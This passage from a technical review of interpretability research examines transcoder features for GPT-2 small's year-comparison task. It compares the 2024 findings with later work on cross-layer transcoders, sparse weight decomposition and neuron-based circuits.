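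The top-k curve gives better evidence that a few features can reproduce most of the full transcoder's effect on this task. However, a few broad features can score well on its metric without locating the start year, as the invented features P and Q did. The 2024 test did not measure how sharp the cutoff was, so it is unknown whether a few features reproduce the sharp cutoff or only the general preference for later years.

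The study did not measure whether the verbal account matches the features. Doing so would require replacing each feature with an idealised unit that fires over a set range of start years and produces a simple step in the logits, then running the model with these units and checking how much performance is left. The paper instead plots the curves of four layer-10 features, three of which fit the account. The fourth, tc10[5315], does not, although it is among the 24 features that vary most with the start year and has a large effect on the result.

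### Errors that build up across layers

In the ablation test, everything before MLP10 is the original model, so the features receive exactly the input that MLP10 would. The explanation of why they fire can also reflect errors from an earlier transcoder, because it traces them back to layer-0 features using the transcoder for MLP0, one of the two with the largest errors.

An appendix of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* shows what such errors can do to a layer-8 feature that fires mostly on the word "caught". In the original model, the feature's activation was 19.97 on one input and 0.81 on another, a ratio of about 25. With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, and the ratio fell below 2. The feature still activated more strongly on the first input, but the transcoders had largely failed to reproduce what the earlier MLPs contributed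 to the difference. Someone tracing the feature through those transcoders could correctly explain why it responds to "caught" but miss why it barely activates on the other input in the original model.

There is no evidence that the year features have the same problem, and a start year is a simpler signal than the context of a verb. Replacing the MLPs before layer 10 with their transcoders would test whether features 1954, 21238 and 10437 still respond to the same ranges of start years.

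Dunefsky and colleagues list this kind of error first among their limitations, acknowledging that a transcoder is an approximation and may lose key information. By cross-entropy loss, they find transcoders about as unfaithful to the model as sparse autoencoders, and they leave a comparison of the errors themselves to future work. They also note that their method treats attention patterns as fixed. This affects the tracing but not the ablation test, because replacing MLP10 doesn't change what a9.h1 does. Finally, they say that they present only a few qualitative case studies and that more systematic analysis would strengthen the results.

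## Later tests with cross-layer transcoders, sparse weights and neurons

The 2024 account is based on one transcoder for one layer, and a different method might divide the same computation into quite different parts. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, checks this most directly by repeating the year task on GPT-2 small with another kind of transcoder. The study is undated but builds on methods from 2025.

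### The year task with a cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder has features in every layer of the model. Each feature reads the input of the MLP in its own layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature, but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. A layer-8 feature therefore helps reproduce the outputs of MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11.

Goodfire trained such a transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total, and about 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy is 59%, which presumably means the model's top prediction stays the same on 59% of tokens when the transcoder replaces every MLP. For the year task, Goodfire added the transcoder's error back at each layer, so the features received the same inputs as in the original model.

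To choose features, Goodfire used a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens, the researchers kept the 16 features that contributed most. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and measured how each feature affects each candidate year y:

a(YY) × (d₁ + d₂ + …) · u(y)

Here a is the feature's activation, the d's are its decoder vectors for the different layers, and u(y) is the unembedding vector for y. As with a neuron, the start year changes only the multiplier a.

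Goodfire selected nine features by hand to present and gives the layer of only the first. The other layers in the table are inferred from the feature numbers, assuming the numbering runs through the layers in order. The one layer Goodfire gives is consistent with this assumption.

| Feature | Layer | Start years that activate it | End years it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | Nearly all, about equally | Above 12, especially above 60 |
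| 407684 | 8 | Nearly all, about equally | Above about 15 |
| 451291 | 9 | Most, with gaps | Mainly above 39 |
| 461858 | 9 | 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 7 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | 8 | Below 27 | Low years |
| 399423 | 8 | Odd years | Even years |
| 456115 | 9 | Not reported | Multiples of five |
| 475549 | 9 | Mainly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

Feature 425104 raises the logit of 62 even when the war began in year 90, so it doesn't compare years. Yet on ordinary text it fires most strongly on the larger years in passages full of dates. Goodfire calls this mismatch unclear and suggests that looking at one feature in isolation may be misleading. A simpler explanation may be that the feature fires when a large number is likely to come next. Every prompt in the test calls for a later year, so such a feature would fire on all of them, whatever the start year.

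Feature 402486 favours small numbers. For a war that began in 1711, small numbers such as 15 or 20 are the most likely correct answers, although Goodfire describes favouring them as seemingly incorrect for the task. The model's probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year, so some part of the model must also make distant years less likely. Features 402486 and 461858 both do this for early start years. The 2024 description, in which a feature makes the years after a certain range more likely, leaves out this upper limit.

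The parity feature is harder to assess. Outside the year task, it fires most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire concludes that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case, but this conclusion rests only on a heatmap and a list of top examples. The feature ranked sixth of 146 in its contribution to the logit of 20, so it may help the model choose among later years without helping it tell later years from earlier ones.

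### Why these features differ from those of 2024

Much of the difference could come from how the researchers chose the features. A feature that always favours years above 12 helps on a prompt about a war that began in 1711, whether or not it responds to the start year. Goodfire's ranking on that one prompt will include it, while the 2024 ranking by variance excludes it. The two studies may have found different parts of the same mechanism. Goodfire acknowledges that combining scores from many prompts might remove some distracting features and give a cleaner circuit.

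The narrow features are a more serious challenge to the 2024 account. Goodfire suspects that many features like 461858 exist for other start years, each covering a small range. If so, the cross-layer transcoder's features work more like a lookup table than the three broad range features do. But Goodfire did not search for those other features, and a search on the 1711 prompt would tend to find features specific to 11.

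The layers also differ, with none of the nine features coming from layer 10. Those in layers 7 and 8 read the residual stream before a9.h1 writes to it, so they must get the start year through earlier heads, whereas the 2024 analysis traced it through a9.h1. Each of the nine can also write directly into the transcoder's reconstruction of MLP10's output, so the transcoder may attribute to earlier layers computation that MLP10 does itself.

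In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit they knew. The transcoders could rewrite the model's chains of several steps as sums of single steps, which reproduced its behaviour but hid how the model had produced it. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, because a computation that passes through two features in turn adds two activations to the penalty, while a single feature that writes to both layers adds only one. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

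Goodfire's results show that the choice of transcoder and prompts strongly affects which features a researcher finds, but they can't show that the 2024 features are wrong. Goodfire also warns that direct logit attribution was developed for ordinary transformer components and may not work for features that write several vectors. It reports no ablations, so it is unknown how much GPT-2 small's answers depend on any of the nine features.

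### Fewer connections with sparse weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, used the year task to compare the size of the circuits that different methods produce. Their own method needs no replacement network. It starts from one of the model's weight matrices, W, and approximates it as a product of two matrices in which most entries are zero:

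W ≈ AB

Yan and colleagues applied this to the output projection of MLP8, the matrix that turns 3,072 neuron activations into the 768 numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream. The product has 768 intermediate units. Each unit takes input from some of the neurons through A and outputs to some of the 768 dimensions through B. They count each nonzero weight of a unit as one connection.

For the main comparison, the researchers chose replacements whose effects on the model's cross-entropy loss differed by at most 0.001, because a smaller circuit means little if its replacement reproduces the model less accurately. They ranked the units of each replacement by their estimated effect on the task, using 80,000 greater-than prompts. They kept the top k units, set the others to their average activation, and measured performance on 12,240 other prompts. Sparse weights needed far fewer connections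 than transcoders on greater-than and on the three other tasks.

The exact greater-than figures come from a variant in which the researchers set the discarded units to zero. Keeping the full task score took 12,303 connections with sparse weights and 184,320 with a transcoder of 3,072 features. The comparison was not matched, because the figure for sparse weights comes from a sparser version that raised the model's loss by 0.0083, while the transcoder raised it by 0.0005.

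The fifteenfold gap in connections also overstates the difference in the number of parts. Each transcoder feature in this test connects to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 output dimensions, for a total of 3,840 connections, so 184,320 connections correspond to 48 features. The sparser decomposition averages 768 connections per unit, so its 12,303 connections correspond to about 16 units if the selected units are typical. It would then use about a third as many units as the transcoder uses features, with a fifth as many connections each.

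These results provide little evidence about MLP10, because MLP8 affects the output mostly through later MLPs. The transcoder was also at a disadvantage, because transcoders are designed to replace a whole MLP, including its nonlinear step, and the output projection is only a linear map.

In an appendix, Yan and colleagues compared the methods on all of MLP8, using a transcoder with 24,576 features, the same width as the 2024 transcoders. With sparse weights, removing fewer connections often caused the same damage, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons that counted units or measured how much performance the kept units preserved. This transcoder was trained on only 6.3 million tokens, about a tenth as many as the 2024 transcoders.

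The task score is the average logit of the correct years minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Like the 2024 score, it can be high without a sharp change in logits at the start year. The researchers compared it with the full score rather than with the layer's own contribution.

Yan and colleagues examined layer 10 in a separate, qualitative check. They decomposed the output projections of all 12 MLPs and ranked the resulting 9,208 units by their importance for greater-than. GPT-5.5 then labelled some of the top units based on the passages that activated them most. Two of the top three units in layer 10 were labelled "numeric/year", and the third "species/name". However, the passages came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and many of those quoted are about lobsters. The check suggests that some important units in layer 10 respond to years, but it doesn't show which start years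 they respond to most strongly or which end years they make more likely.

### A stronger baseline for neurons

In the 2024 ablation test, a few transcoder features outperformed the same number of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to distrust such comparisons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, and circuits of neurons were as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

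They attribute the poor results for neurons in earlier work to two choices. One was that researchers had often used the dimensions of the MLP's output as their "neurons" instead of the activations inside the MLP, which made circuits about 100 times larger. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues instead ablated the 3,072 activations inside the MLP.

The ranking method is more relevant. Most earlier work estimated a unit's effect with integrated gradients, which averages the effect of small changes along a path between two inputs and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for each input and needs only one backward pass. Using RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. The 2024 ranking by variance is cruder than either method.

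Arora and colleagues also set discarded units to their average activation and measured how much of the gap between an empty circuit and the full model a circuit recovers. The 2024 test did neither. Their results make the 2024 features' advantage over neurons less certain, but they don't show that neurons would do as well on the year task, because they studied a different model and task and compared neurons with autoencoder features, not transcoder features.

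### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are better units than researchers had assumed, transcoders may be learning features that match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They measured the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors and each neuron's weights. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and unrelated vectors with this many dimensions have cosines close to 0. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have cosines above a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the weights of the same neuron.

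With a cutoff of 0.7, neuron features made up between 4% and 31% of all features in the later half of each model's layers. They fire much more often than other features, so they accounted for between 14% and 59% of the active features, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. With a cutoff of 0.6, at a layer two thirds of the way through each model, the range was 38% to 83%. MLP10 is the second-to-last MLP in GPT-2 small, so it is in the later layers, where neuron features tend to be most common in these models.

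Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, since a feature that reflects the model should appear in both. They used one layer of Gemma 3 4B and transcoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations. Of about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the other transcoder, including 7,600 neuron features. Of a million features, 22,000 recurred, including 10,500 neuron features. Most of the features added by making the transcoder larger therefore did not recur in a second training run.

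They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. This seems too strong given their results for another type of transcoder, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. When it had 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features were not copies of single neurons. The GPT-2 transcoders are neither type, since they use a plain ReLU with an L1 penalty.

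A toy example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, shows that a transcoder can match a network's outputs while computing them differently. To look for such differences, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, just as high for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for the other features.

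Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron. They call the evidence preliminary, but it fits the concern of Lange and colleagues.

Their arithmetic case is the closest to the year task. Other researchers had traced much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting these to zero cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in one transcoder that write to the same part of the output, and removing them all cut accuracy to 30.6%. Sixty-three of the features closely matched the neurons' output directions. Removing only those 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

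The researchers attribute the 24 weaker features to incomplete training. That is hard to reconcile with the further drop of 45 percentage points when these features were removed along with the other 63. Each group may compensate when the other is removed, in which case removing one group at a time would underestimate the importance of both.

### What transcoders add, and the missing test on GPT-2

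Transcoders still did better than neurons in several respects, including reproducing the MLP's output vectors more accurately. However, a small set of neurons preserved the model's predictions better once the researchers had trained a linear correction for those neurons. The 2024 neuron baseline had no such correction.

Transcoders also capture very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the target pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the best neuron.

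In another case, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active, but one also fired on "transparent", another on other colours, and the third on similar-sounding strings such as "ted". One of the researchers' transcoders, however, had features that fired only on "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with one such feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The range features in GPT-2 might likewise combine a few neurons, each responding to a messier set of start years.

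It is unknown whether they do, because Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test GPT-2. All the models they tested have gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input after passing one through a nonlinear function. They therefore had to derive two approximate input directions for each neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. A GPT-2 neuron computes only one weighted sum, so its input weights can be compared directly with a feature's encoder.

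The missing test would be easy to run because GPT-2 small and its transcoders are public. It would compare the encoder and decoder vectors of features 1954, 21238 and 10437 with the input and output weights of MLP10's 3,072 neurons. If each feature closely matched one neuron, the 2024 study would have found cleaner versions of units already in the model. If each matched a weighted sum of a few neurons, as in the "red" case, the transcoder would have grouped neurons in a way the 2023 analysis did not. If the features matched neither single neurons nor such sums, training a second transcoder from different starting weights would show whether the same three features appear again.
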